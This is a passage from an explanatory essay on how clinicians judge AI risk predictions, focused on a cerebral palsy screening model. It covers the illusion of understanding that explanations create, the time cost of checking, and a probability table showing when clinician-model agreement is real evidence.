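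It probably helped that the clinicians committed to a judgement before they saw the score. Le and colleagues summarise research in which deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice. But in studies of radiologists, it also made them less likely to use advice that was better than their own judgement.

### The illusion of understanding and the cost of checking

Clinicians who find a clenched fist where the timeline rises may feel that they know how the model reasons. Sporsem and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding and worry that clinicians will treat the system as a near-equal colleague whose opinions need little scrutiny. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) warn that explanations developers compute after the fact can have a similar effect, which they call "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s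 pros ‘not what they appear’*).

The timeline avoids part of this problem because its values come directly from the model. The illusion comes from the reasons clinicians supply themselves. A team could measure it by showing clinicians new clips and asking them to predict where the model's risk estimate will rise. If they expect a peak at every clenched fist and the model's estimate does not rise, they have misunderstood the model. Given the results of Buçinca and colleagues, such prediction tasks are a poor guide to decisions, but they are suitable for measuring this illusion.

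Checking also takes time, which Sporsem and colleagues think is worthwhile where mistakes are serious and someone must answer for them. The extra time varies. Fetal age estimates took 17.2 seconds with the prediction and 19.6 with an explanation added, a difference that could be due to chance, whereas participants who explored evidence in the word task took about 20 seconds longer than those who got a recommendation. If a ward doctor needed an extra 20 seconds for each of 20 patients, the discharge round would last nearly seven minutes longer. A team could reduce this by inviting a check only when the doctor's own estimate and the score differ, but it would then miss cases where the two agree and are both wrong.

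### When agreement is evidence that a model is right

Clinicians in Norway trusted predictions they could compare with their own judgement. Whether this trust is justified depends on how often the clinicians are right and whether the model tends to make the same mistakes.

Suppose one in ten infants has cerebral palsy, as in the Norwegian screening programme. Suppose also that a clinician and a model each flag 70% of the infants who have it and 10% of those who do not, roughly as they did in the published test. The table gives the chance of cerebral palsy under two assumptions.

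| Clinician and model | Their mistakes are unrelated | They always make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the infant | 84% | 44% |
| Only one flags the infant | 21% | Never happens |
| Neither flags the infant | 1% | 4% |

Without the model, a flag from the clinician means a 44% chance. If the model makes all the same mistakes as the clinician, its agreement adds nothing. If its mistakes are unrelated to the clinician's, agreement nearly doubles the chance. An infant whom only the model flags then has a 21% chance, compared with 4% based on the clinician's judgement alone. Watching infant eight more closely would be proportionate if the mistakes are unrelated.

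Nobody knows how much the Norwegian model's mistakes overlap with the clinicians'. Its developers trained it on later diagnoses rather than clinicians' first impressions, which should make its mistakes more independent of theirs. But the model and the clinicians both rely on the same movements and may miss the same mild cases.

Agreement with clinicians on easy cases is weak evidence that a model works. Nine in ten infants in the programme are healthy, so a model that gave every infant a risk of 1% would agree with experienced clinicians most of the time. Agreement on the first seven infants could therefore build trust without showing that the model recognised cerebral palsy. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build trust in the same way.

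Clinicians' agreement with a model's reasons is even weaker evidence of better decisions. In the Australian interviews, 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses saw correct warnings that a patient was about to deteriorate, along with explanations from two methods that named different causes or ranked them differently. For one patient, only one of the methods listed the vital sign that had set off the alarm. These differences did not greatly concern the clinicians as long as the prediction was accurate, and some said that different evidence often leads to the same decision. Twelve linked trust to agreement with their own thinking, and one doctor preferred a method because it "fits with my ground truth".

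This tolerance makes sense in the interviews because the researchers had chosen only correct predictions, but at the bedside the clinician needs to find out whether the prediction is accurate. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* lists plausible predictions that conflict with clinicians' reasoning as a subject for further research.

A prediction can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. In an experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians gave more doses of an effective drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, and then judged the drug more effective for those patients, regardless of their opinions of AI. Similarly, clinicians who watch an infant more closely because of a high score may find more signs because they are looking harder. The later diagnosis is a fairer check on the model if the doctor who makes it does not know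 the score.
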